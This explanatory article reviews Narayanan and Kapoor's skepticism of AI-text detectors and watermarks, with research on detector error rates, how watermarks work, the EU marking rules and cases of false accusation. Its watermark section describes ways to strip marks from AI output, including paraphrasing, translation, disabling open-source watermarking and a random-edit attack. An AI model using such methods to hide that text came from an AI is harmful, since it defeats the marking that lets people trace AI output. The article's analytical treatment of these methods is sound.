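# Arvind Narayanan's skepticism of AI-text detectors and watermarking

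## What has Narayanan said about AI-text detectors and watermarks?

In 2023, Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and his frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor thought that software for detecting AI-written text was inaccurate and might be doing more harm than good. They also thought that watermarks, which are hidden marks in AI output, would not stop anyone determined to get around them. The two write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, formerly called *AI Snake Oil*, and published a book under the older title in September 2024. Hendrix (2024), who interviewed them both for Tech Policy Press, explains that "AI snake oil" refers to AI that does not and cannot work as advertised.

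### Detectors, watermarks and provenance standards

An AI-text detector is software that estimates from the text alone whether an AI wrote it. Edward Tian, an undergraduate at Narayanan's university, Princeton, wrote one of the first popular detectors, GPTZero, as a thesis project. He released it in January 2023, about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Mark Bernstein in the *Princeton Alumni Weekly*, GPTZero scores a text on "perplexity", which is how unpredictable the wording is, and "burstiness", which is how much that unpredictability varies across the text. Human writing tends to score higher on both, so low scores suggest that an AI wrote the text. More than 23,000 teachers had signed up by the time Bernstein wrote his article.

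A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as AI-written, and its false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it misses. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors in June 2026, rightly reported the two rates separately, since they are measured on different sets of texts and neither can be calculated from the other.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI system puts into its output so that software can later recognise it. Detectors look for traces that AI writing happens to carry, whereas watermarking changes the model to add a trace deliberately, typically with a secret key that the checking software also has (MIT lecture notes, 2026). Watermarking only works if the model's owner cooperates.

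A provenance standard attaches signed records to a file, showing where it came from and how people edited it. The best-known example is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

### The June 2023 essay

Kapoor and Narayanan made their case in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 16 June 2023. They were concerned with propaganda, scams and fake pictures. They mention schools only as a place where attempts at detection had already gone wrong, and they do not mention academic publishers.

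They begin by arguing that fakes are less new than people feared. Someone skilled with Photoshop could already make nearly anything look real, so for many purposes generative AI mostly made fakes cheaper to produce. With disinformation, the expensive part is getting a fake in front of people, and AI does not make that cheaper. Their example is a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that spread on Twitter in May 2023 and briefly moved the stock market. The AI image was clumsy, with fence bars melting into one another, but it spread because the account behind it had a blue check mark and looked like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with large followings reposted it. An old photograph of another bombing might have worked just as well. They make exceptions for nonconsensual sexual images and for cloned voices in scams, where the technology gave wrongdoers something new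 and a single fake can do serious damage.

The heading over the passage on detection, "Making it harder to generate fakes is neither feasible nor useful", is slightly odd, because watermarks and detectors only make fakes easier to recognise after they have been generated. The "nor useful" half follows from the earlier claim about distribution. The passage is mostly an attempt to show the "neither feasible" half, one tool at a time.

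Kapoor and Narayanan start with the provenance standard C2PA. It lets a news agency show that a picture came from the agency, but joining is voluntary and propagandists won't join. They add that by mid-2023, after more than four years of development, the standard had seen no meaningful adoption. They also cite a study in which provenance information made people more suspicious of doctored media, as intended, but sometimes led them to disbelieve honest media that lacked it. This last finding is arguably the more serious objection, since wider adoption could make files without provenance records look even more suspicious. Still, near the end of the essay they write that when people can no longer judge by the content, the trustworthiness of its source matters much more. That is close to the reasoning behind C2PA, so they seem to object more to relying on a voluntary technical standard than to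 its aim.

"Watermarks are accurate," they concede, but people can easily get around them. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that watermarked its output, was open for anyone to download, so a user could remove the watermarking feature before generating anything. If the model runs on a company's servers, a user can't alter it but can have a second model, one without a watermark, rephrase the text. They suggested LLaMA, Meta's language model. The second model can be weaker than the first, so a company's watermarking scheme depends on nobody else offering a decent paraphraser without a watermark.

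Kapoor and Narayanan report no experiment on either route. The first hardly needs one, but how well paraphrasing removes a watermark has to be tested. Both routes also assume that a person is trying to hide something. The essay does not rule out that a watermark would catch a student who pastes a chatbot's answer into an assignment unchanged.

For text without a watermark, the remaining option is what they call classifiers, a term that covers AI-text detectors and their counterparts for images. They write that text classifiers are inaccurate and that OpenAI's own missed about three-quarters of AI-generated text. That figure describes one tool in 2023, and detectors have improved since.

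They thought better of classifiers for images and video, which they believed worked for the moment, but they expected these to fail in the long run because generators would keep improving and AI involvement is a matter of degree. A person can generate a picture outright, alter it heavily or only touch it up, and a fully generated picture is probably easier to detect than an edited one. They make this point about images and video, but it also applies to prose, since a writer may have a chatbot draft an essay, reorganise it or just fix the grammar. Two of the detectors that Epoch AI tested, Pangram and GPTZero, now sometimes return a "Mixed" verdict for a document that looks part human and part AI. This partly addresses the problem, but teachers still have to decide how much help is too much.

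Kapoor and Narayanan understood why these tools appeal to people. They preferred stronger fact-checking and shared fingerprints of known fakes, but this may leave platforms and journalists dealing with a problem that AI companies created, whereas watermarking at least has the companies do something. They still argued that "an ineffective approach is ineffective no matter how intuitively appealing."

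### The evidence of harm

In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that the spread of detection tools "may be harming more than helping", and they give two examples from 2023. At the University of California, Davis, a professor wrongly accused a student of cheating, and the student had panic attacks before the university cleared the matter up. For this case they cite a *USA Today* report on teachers' use of detectors. At Texas A&M University–Commerce, an instructor threatened to fail a whole class after asking ChatGPT whether the students' answers were AI-generated. Kapoor and Narayanan add that these are not isolated examples and point to a Twitter account that collected students' stories of false accusation.

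The essay's only accuracy figure, missing three-quarters of AI text, is a false negative rate, so it doesn't measure the risk of falsely accusing students. That risk depends on the false positive rate, which the essay doesn't give. If a teacher runs 100 AI-written essays and 100 honest ones through a detector that misses 75 of the AI-written ones, it might flag none of the honest essays or thirty of them. A company can even reduce false accusations by setting its detector to flag only the clearest cases, which makes it miss more AI text. A high miss rate is therefore a good reason to think a detector is poor at catching cheats, but doesn't by itself show that it endangers honest students.

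The instructor in the Texas case had not used a dedicated detector. Within days, Plagiarism Today's *Professor Falsely Accuses Students of ChatGPT Plagiarism* (2023) pointed out that developers can use language models to build detectors, but a chatbot is not designed to recognise AI writing when asked. OpenAI gave teachers a similar warning in guidance that Schneier on Security's *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2023) quoted that September, saying that ChatGPT's replies to such questions "are random and have no basis in fact". Kapoor and Narayanan describe the incident accurately, but it shows how readily a worried teacher will trust a machine's answer, not how often dedicated detectors are wrong.

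The remaining evidence, the Davis student's case and the collected stories, shows that false accusations happened and hurt people. Judging whether the tools did more harm than good would also require knowing how common false accusations were and how much real cheating the tools caught. The essay provides neither, so its "may" is justified.

### His other statements

Narayanan had earlier written about AI and schoolwork on his own. In the AI Snake Oil post *Students are acing their homework by turning in machine-generated essays. Good*, written in the era of GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, he compared text generators to calculators. He did not condone cheating. When an essay teaches writing or critical thinking, he wanted instructors to move it into the classroom or redesign it so that a language model would not help. Part of that advice depended on the weaknesses of models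 at the time. He was glad to see essays that were pure tedium disappear. He also thought that banning students from using AI would not fix existing problems in education.

Soon after ChatGPT came out, Narayanan tried it on the final exam from his information security course. Bernstein quotes him as saying that he had to read some of the answers three times before he was sure they were nonsense. He was judging whether the answers were right, not who wrote them, but his experience suggests that even then an expert could settle little with a quick look.

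Narayanan and Kapoor state their position most bluntly in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, the AI as Normal Technology post that announced the Knight essay. They write that watermarking, provenance and detection are "barking up the wrong tree" and add, "They won't work, and they solve a non-problem." They were writing about disinformation, which they thought AI had made cheaper but not different in kind, so it would be a mistake to read these remarks as a judgment on cheating in schools.

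In September 2024, while he and Kapoor were promoting their book, Narayanan told Hendrix that broken AI often appeals to broken institutions. His example was hiring software, not detectors, and the Knight essay had not called detectors snake oil either. Speaking about social media moderation in the same interview, he said that someone who has been wrongly censored needs a person to hear them out, however accurate the automated process is measured to be. This remark is closer to the student cases, since a student disputing a detector's verdict is in much the same position.

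He returned to education in November 2025, again writing alone, with a short piece in a *Chronicle of Higher Education* forum, Mounk, Narayanan and colleagues' *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (2025). He again used the examples of the calculator and the logarithm tables he had to use as a student in India. He argued that colleges should take the chance to separate essential skills from incidental ones, and that AI had exposed a good deal of drudgery that already existed in American coursework.

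In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended treating AI as a "normal technology" unless some discontinuity arrives, explained why he was not very worried about AI that improves itself, and asked how people's roles will change as the systems advance. A search found no remarks from him on watermarking after June 2023, so his view on record dates from before companies had put text watermarks into wide use.

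## Are AI-text detectors as unreliable as he said?

Kapoor and Narayanan were right when they called text detectors inaccurate in June 2023. The best commercial detectors have improved a great deal since then and now rarely flag text that a person wrote unaided. They still miss much of the output of some AI models, and a score alone can't show that a particular student or author cheated. Narayanan's more recent argument about detectors is about scale and assumes a very accurate detector.

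### How detectors work

One kind of detector relies on perplexity, as GPTZero did from the start. It runs the text through a language model, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and combines those probabilities into a single score. For a text of N words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln p(word | earlier words))

If the model gives every word a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. AI writing tends to score low because language models favour likely words. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero still worked this way in 2026. But people can write predictably too. The Markup explained in *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) that people tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler grammar in a second language, which detectors can mistake for AI writing.

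The other kind is a classifier that learns from examples which features separate human texts from AI texts. Pangram, the detector at the centre of most recent arguments, works this way and doesn't use perplexity. Its makers also use "hard-negative mining": they find human texts that the classifier gets wrong and retrain it on them. A trained classifier need not treat plain writing as AI writing, but it depends on its examples, so it can misjudge text from a new AI model.

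### Why the base rate matters

A teacher who knows only a detector's false positive rate can't work out how many of the flagged students are innocent, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all the texts checked that are AI-written.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, and AI wrote 1,000 of them. OpenAI's own figures, reported by the news site DIGIT, show that the classifier OpenAI launched in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. At those rates, it would correctly flag 260 essays and wrongly flag 810, so about 76% of the flagged students would be innocent. A detector that catches 98% and wrongly flags 0.5%, as good detectors can in favourable tests, would correctly flag 980 essays and wrongly flag 45, so about 4% of the flagged students would be innocent.

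If b is the base rate, d the share of AI text caught and f the false positive rate, the innocent share of all flags is f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db]. The same two detectors give very different results as the base rate changes:

| AI-written essays per 10,000 | Innocent share of flags at OpenAI's 2023 rates | Innocent share at 98% caught, 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 4% |
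| 5,000 | 26% | 0.5% |

Teachers usually don't know the base rate. In a class where nobody used AI, every flag is wrong, however good the detector.

Even a tiny error rate produces many false flags if universities check enough work. Pangram says its detector wrongly flags only 1 text in 10,000. *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (Tim Requarth, 2026) recounts how Narayanan accepted that figure and supposed that instructors checked everything a student submitted over four years, some 500 to 1,000 pieces of writing. Between 5% and 10% of students would then face a false accusation at some point.

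The arithmetic is correct, since the chance of getting through 1,000 such checks without an error is about 90%. But the result depends heavily on the number of checks. Northern Illinois University supposes that a first-year student writes ten essays. At that rate, a student would write 40 over four years and have about a 0.4% chance of at least one error. The calculation also treats errors as independent. If they fall mostly on a few people whose style resembles AI writing, fewer students would face an accusation, but some would face several.

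### The evidence from 2023

OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023, a month after the Knight essay, because of its "low rate of accuracy". The company had warned from the start that the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and was sometimes extremely confident when wrong.

That year Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford published *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The average false positive rate was 61.3%, according to Gizmodo's *AI Detectors Discriminate Against Non-English Speakers*, whereas the detectors correctly classified more than 90% of essays by American eighth-graders. According to Stanford Electrical Engineering, all seven detectors wrongly flagged 18 of the 91 essays, and at least one detector flagged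 89 of them. The 61.3% average is bad, but the count of 89 is the least useful of these figures because adding more detectors makes it more likely that at least one will be wrong.

Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools, including Turnitin, which many universities already used to check for plagiarism. They called the tools "neither accurate nor reliable", as the CUNY Graduate Center notes, and found that the typical error was labelling AI text as human. Liang and colleagues gave much stronger evidence that detectors could harm honest writers.

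### How much better are they now?

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and customer reviews, and on counterparts that four AI models wrote for each passage. Depending on the genre, Pangram wrongly flagged 0% to 0.75% of the human passages and missed at most 2% of the AI ones. GPTZero's false positive rate reached 2.4% and its false negative rate 7%, both on short reviews. Originality.ai did about as well as GPTZero. The fourth, an open-source detector built on RoBERTa, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human text, so whether detectors are reliable still depends on which one a teacher uses.

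These are close to best-case figures, because Jabarian and Imas gave each detector the threshold that worked best for each genre on the passages being tested. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels, and no teacher could know those values in advance. When they used fixed thresholds instead, Pangram still made almost no errors on medium and long passages.

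Other researchers have found similarly few false positives on writing from before ChatGPT. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts from 2009 to 2018. GPTZero also seems to have improved. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reported in 2024 that GPTZero and a rival, Copyleaks, had wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of 500 college application essays. These results don't quite confirm Pangram's claimed false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. A detector with a true rate of 0.6% could still flag none of 495 human passages.

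The results for missed AI text are much less consistent. Epoch AI gave three leading AI models either a basic prompt, such as a request for a story about a lost dog, or five passages by a real author to imitate. No detector missed more than two of the 297 passages from basic prompts. When the models imitated an author, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect. Pangram missed nearly half of Gemini's imitations of scientists, although the sample was only 33 passages.

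Nakajima and Mizuno tested how well detectors work on new AI models. They had 23 models released between 2023 and 2026 reduce published abstracts to key points and then write new abstracts from those points. Detectors trained on a company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the next model's rewrites for 18 of 20 models. But they caught only 27% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. The detectors failed where a new model's vocabulary differed most from that of its predecessors.

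Pangram's results varied just as widely. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. The second figure is worse than the miss rate for which Kapoor and Narayanan criticized OpenAI's classifier in 2023. Nakajima and Mizuno argue more broadly that detectors have to be retested for accuracy whenever a major model comes out. Pangram has since replaced the version they tested, so these figures may be out of date. People who disguise AI text can also often get it past detectors.

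Pangram now errs heavily on the side of letting AI text through. That is probably the right choice where a false accusation could ruin someone's degree, but it makes a "human" verdict weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Are they still biased against non-native writers?

The best recent evidence comes from real admissions essays. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme between 2020 and 2025. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, and they found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. The sample is far larger than the 91 TOEFL essays, although it covers a single competitive programme and mainly one detector. In another post,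 *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix*, Requarth describes a smaller test by researchers in Brussels, in which Pangram flagged none of forty master's theses that non-native speakers had submitted before 2019.

The argument has since widened to race, after several Black authors faced accusations of using AI. In a November post, *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?*, Tuhin Chakrabarty (2026) accepts that Liang and colleagues may have been right in 2023 but calls the claim "ludicrous" in 2026. Chakrabarty is wrong to say that GPTZero didn't exist in 2023, since it came out that January, but right that the old figures don't describe current detectors.

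The post's checks are informal. One of the accused authors had published two stories before ChatGPT, and Pangram labelled both as fully human. This is some evidence that Pangram doesn't simply mistake that author's style for AI writing, but two stories are too few to estimate an error rate for a whole group. Pangram reports no false positives on 25,996 student essays, including those by English learners and by students in every ethnic group. That would be much stronger evidence if someone other than the company had run the test.

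Liam Dugan, who researches AI detection at the University of Pennsylvania, told Requarth that most people might never get a false positive, while others get a disproportionate number because they "just happen to write like AI". Those people may not belong to any group that researchers have thought to test.

### Short extracts and mixed authorship

In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer says a reader accused him of using AI for part of an old post. Pangram labelled that 300-word section 100% AI-written but the whole essay, about 5,000 words, 100% human, both times with high confidence. When deBoer cut the section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled those human too. He says he wrote the whole essay himself.

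Pangram's founder replied that the version deBoer used judges text in segments of roughly 150 to 350 words, and that a 100% result on a single paragraph is much weaker evidence than one on a long essay. The segment size helps explain another of deBoer's experiments, in which he added 71 words by ChatGPT to 239 of his own and Pangram rated the whole text 100% AI. That percentage is supposed to be the share of the text that AI wrote, though many readers take it as a degree of certainty. The segment size doesn't explain why Pangram flagged the disputed section.

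In about fifteen minutes, he also managed to write a hundred words that Pangram labelled as AI. Pangram's founder compared this to carrying a gun-shaped object through an airport scanner. The comparison is a fair defence of the average error rate, since few people try to trigger a detector, but deBoer worries that some people naturally write in a way that triggers one.

Detectors are harder to evaluate on text of mixed authorship, because people disagree about the right answer. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from four fields. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model rewrote abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them, depending on the period, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%.

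Karr and colleagues present this as honest writers being penalized for acceptable help, but their prompt asked the model to rewrite the prose and make it sound more human, which is far more than correcting grammar. A detector that flags the result is arguably right about the wording. Whether the writer broke a rule depends on the institution, and a detector can't show who had the ideas.

They also found that Pangram flagged 15% of unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero 9%. Nobody knows how many of those abstracts were written with AI, so these are not confirmed errors. The share Pangram flagged ranged from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Neither detector flagged any older abstracts in either field, so greater use of AI by theologians seems a more likely explanation for the gap than a higher rate of false positives on theological prose, but the data aren't enough to be sure.

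### What a score says about one person

In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that people misunderstand what "accurate" means for a detector. Accuracy is the share of a detector's labels that are correct, so it depends on the mix of texts in the test. If people wrote 95% of the texts, a program that always answers "human" is 95% accurate but useless. Bender criticises Pangram for publishing some case studies that report only false positives and others that report only false negatives. She also objects to a Pangram web page headed "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", whose only evidence is Pangram's own scores.

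Bender is also suspicious of the company's result of zero errors on 25,996 essays, because perfect scores often mean that something went wrong with a test, such as test essays slipping into the training data. That is worth checking, but the result is not absurd, since a detector with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would make no errors in about one in thirteen tests of that size.

Requarth began as a critic of Pangram, writing that it was suitable for studying trends across many texts but not for judging individual writers. On 17 April 2026, after going back to the research and calling independent computer scientists, he added a correction saying that he had got this partly wrong and that Pangram was quite accurate on fully AI-generated text, even short passages. He still objected to its chief executive publicly accusing named journalists based on its scores.

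He later borrowed a distinction from medicine, between how well a drug works in a controlled trial and in ordinary patients. Pangram has done well in controlled tests, but Requarth knew of no plan by the company or by Substack, the newsletter platform that adopted it, to measure its errors in everyday use. This seems the right distinction. Good test results are a reason to take a flag seriously, but the person who receives it still needs to look at drafts, earlier work and the writer's explanation.

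### Schools and publishers

Many universities have decided against using detectors for misconduct cases. Requarth reports that New York University, where he teaches, has switched off Turnitin's detector, and that the University of Texas at Austin has banned outside detection software for evaluating student work. He lists Berkeley, Yale and MIT among those that reached the same conclusion. Turnitin says its detector "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions against a student", according to the ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*.

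A case at Adelphi University in New York shows the harm that can result when a university mishandles a detector's flag. In November 2024, a professor reported a first-year student, Orion Newby, after Turnitin gave his essay an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI and said he had worked with a tutor from the university's support programme. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both classified it as human-written. Adelphi still found him responsible, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal. He sued, and his family told Newsday that they had spent six figures on legal costs.

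In January 2026 the judge, Randy Sue Marber, annulled the finding in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. She relied on an email in which the professor undermined the accusation, and on the university's failure to consider the other two detectors' results or allow Newby an adviser. The same official had decided both the case and the appeal. She did not rule on whether Turnitin was accurate. The two "human" results were not strong evidence by themselves, since many detectors miss AI text, but Adelphi had no good reason to ignore them while relying on Turnitin's.

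Without detectors, teachers would still accuse students of using AI. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a law firm's guide, contrasts Newby's case with that of a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled after a professor concluded, without a detector, that he had used AI in an exam. A court dismissed his complaint because he had received a proper hearing. People are also worse than good software at recognizing AI text. When Isley and colleagues showed admissions officers essays that GPTZero had classified as human-written or AI-written, the officers could tell the two apart better than chance but far from reliably, and they gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written.

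Publishers and conferences have gone further than many universities. Nakajima and Mizuno report that in 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to screen every submission to its position paper track and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review.

In book publishing, the best-known case is Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl*. Ballard self-published it in February 2025, and Hachette then released it in Britain and planned an American edition. Readers had been complaining about its prose for months, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026), and Pangram had flagged it. In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the American edition, a day after The New York Times approached it with evidence of AI use. Hachette said it had carried out a thorough review, The Washington Times (2026) reported, so the decision didn't rest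 on a detector's score alone. Ballard denied using AI and said a hired editor had used it, according to Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026). If so, Pangram could have been right about the text without showing who was responsible for it.

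## Can a watermark show that a text came from an AI?

A watermark can give strong evidence that a particular company's AI helped produce a text, if the text is long enough and nobody has thoroughly reworded it. A missing watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Kapoor and Narayanan were right that determined people can get around watermarks, and later research supports this claim better than their essay did. A watermark can still reveal that someone pasted in a chatbot's answer and changed little.

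### How a watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published a scheme that researchers still use as a test case. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each choice, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The watermarking software steps in at this point:

1. It uses the previous token, along with a secret key if the company wants to keep the scheme private, to set up a random number generator.
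2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. A different previous token gives a different split.
3. The software raises the score of every green token by the same amount, and the model then chooses as usual.

The text reads normally but contains more green tokens than chance would produce. A detector with the key can recreate each split and count the green tokens, without needing the model. It then calculates

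z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens checked, G is the number that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance.

With γ = 0.5, a 200-token passage would contain an average of 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If 150 are green, z is about 7.1. If someone rewrites the passage so that only 110 are green, z drops to about 1.4. With a threshold of 4, the detector would flag the original but not the rewrite.

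At that threshold, the detector should wrongly flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. A university that checked 9,000 honest essays would expect less than one false flag. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments, the detector caught 98.4% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens. Tom Goldstein, one of the scheme's designers, prefers watermarks to ordinary detectors because watermarks rarely lead to false accusations. Watermark detection also doesn't depend on style, so someone who writes plainly in a second language should be no more likely to be wrongly flagged.

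The low error rate depends on how the detector counts green tokens. If a pair of words such as "Barack Obama" happens to be green and a person repeats it fifty times, the detector may count fifty green tokens. Counting each repeated phrase only once fixes this.

Short texts carry little signal because z grows with the square root of the length. With the same three-quarters of its tokens green, a 40-token passage has a z of only about 3.2. Predictable text also carries little signal, whatever its length. After "Barack", the model will nearly always write "Obama", whichever list that word is on, and much computer code is just as constrained.

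### The watermarks now in use

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024 with a scheme called SynthID-Text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in August 2026 that new models would use a version of the same scheme. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company has since added the watermark to many older models, and users can't turn it off.

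SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament instead of a green list. The model draws several candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities and gives each a random-looking score based on the key and the preceding tokens. The candidate with the higher score wins each round. A detector with the key recalculates the scores of the tokens in a text and checks whether their average is suspiciously high.

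In its "non-distortionary" setting, this method leaves the probabilities behind any single response unchanged, but the watermark can be hard to detect. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, ran the open-source version on two open-weight models and set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. The detector caught 39% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400, but did little better than guessing on code.

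These figures weaken the argument about false accusations. If a university checked 10,000 short essays, 1,000 of them written by a watermarked model, the detector would correctly flag 390 and wrongly flag 90. About 19% of the flagged students would be innocent. Claude's detector may do better, since Nemecek and colleagues used a simple scoring method and don't know Anthropic's settings. No company has published error rates for a text watermark in everyday use.

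### Can people get around them?

Kapoor and Narayanan's simplest objection was that anyone running an open-weight model can leave the watermark out. They still can if separate software adds the watermark as the model picks its words. Developers could instead train the mark into the model. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites research from 2024 showing that a model can learn a watermark from another model's marked text. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the first draft of a European code of practice suggested building marks into the weights of open-weight models during training. This would stop people from just switching the mark off, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further, so the mark would have to survive that too. Nobody can recall the unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

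They also argued that a second model could reword the text. Nemecek and colleagues' review of the research supports this, finding that paraphrasing greatly weakens a watermark and that translation by another model generally destroys it. If the second model has its own watermark, the new text will carry that one instead, but someone checking only for the first company's watermark won't find it. Rewording the text with an unmarked open-weight model adds no new watermark.

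The best theoretical support for their position came five months after the essay. In *Watermarking in the Sand*, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) describe a proof they wrote with three colleagues, which shows that "strong" watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong if an attacker with realistic computing power, and no other model as good as the one that wrote the text, can't remove it without making the text worse.

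The proof assumes that the attacker can tell whether a changed version is as good as the original, and that small changes can reach many good versions. The attacker can then keep making random changes and reject any that lower the quality. Eventually the text is close to a random pick from all the good versions, and the detector will flag it no more often than it flags unmarked text.

Both assumptions are plausible for an essay. The second fails when a question has only one right answer, but then the answer can't carry a watermark either. Edelman and colleagues also tested the attack on three watermarking schemes, including Kirchenbauer's, and removed the marks with a mild loss of quality. They call their version an inefficient proof of concept, but they expect attacks to get easier as models improve.

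A watermark can still survive light editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text from a strict version of their scheme, in which the model uses only green tokens. If someone without the key changes 200 of them, about 800 should still be green, which gives a z of about 19. Real watermarks are weaker and withstand fewer changes, but a student who swaps a few words may well still be caught. Some people who try harder may fail too. After Anthropic's announcement, a tool that claimed to remove Claude's watermark collected more than 10,000 stars on the software site GitHub within a week, though Nemecek and colleagues found no published evidence that it worked.

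So a watermark's usefulness depends on who is using the AI and for what. A propaganda operation has good reason to remove the watermark and the means to do it, while a student in a hurry may not bother, at least until writing apps offer removal as a feature.

### Is marking still voluntary?

Kapoor and Narayanan objected that provenance standards were voluntary, but Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December. That grace period has ended, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

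EU law requires marking that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", according to the European Commission's summary, so the mark doesn't have to be impossible to remove. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which encourages them to combine several methods. According to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026), the code encourages this because no single method meets all four requirements. By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the code's section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

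Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) accept in *Watermarking* that strong watermarks are impossible, but argue that regulators can still audit whether a company has complied with the law. This seems right, because a regulator can check that ordinary output carries a mark without expecting the mark to survive every attack.

The law has also helped C2PA, which Kapoor and Narayanan said had seen no meaningful adoption by mid-2023. Claude now attaches C2PA records to the image files it makes, and Anthropic says camera makers and photo-editing software already use the standard. According to the news-technology body IPTC, companies that signed the code must keep existing records, where feasible, when their systems transform a file, and must forbid users from deliberately stripping them.

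Their description of C2PA's adoption is therefore out of date. More companies now attach records, but the records may not reach the public, because a screenshot or a change of file format can remove them. C2PA also does little for prose, because the record is attached to the file and isn't copied with the words. The biggest change is that an AI company can label a propagandist's picture even if the propagandist hasn't joined C2PA, although the propagandist can still remove the label.

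### What a mark or a missing mark means

A clear watermark shows that the watermarking company's model probably chose many of the words. Like an ordinary detector's flag, it doesn't show who had the ideas or whether the writer broke a rule. Anthropic acknowledges in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that a mark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

Todd Carpenter, who heads the National Information Standards Organization, raised the same problem in August 2026 on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. He considers it acceptable for researchers to write a paper in one language and have an AI translate it into another, but worries that readers who see a yes-or-no flag will treat them the same as people who cheated. Translation is the clearest case because Claude chooses every word, so the whole text carries the watermark. This could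 cause trouble for second-language writers who rely on AI to translate.

Light editing by AI is less of a concern. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude just to clean up a draft could end up with an AI mark on it. But if Claude only corrects the grammar, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and Anthropic expects the few corrections may not register.

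In a passage that Reece reposted, the blogger John Gruber asked what would happen to someone who quotes watermarked text by hand. The watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, not the "invisible characters or something" that Gruber suspected. A short quotation would probably carry too little of the pattern to detect, but a long one could carry enough.

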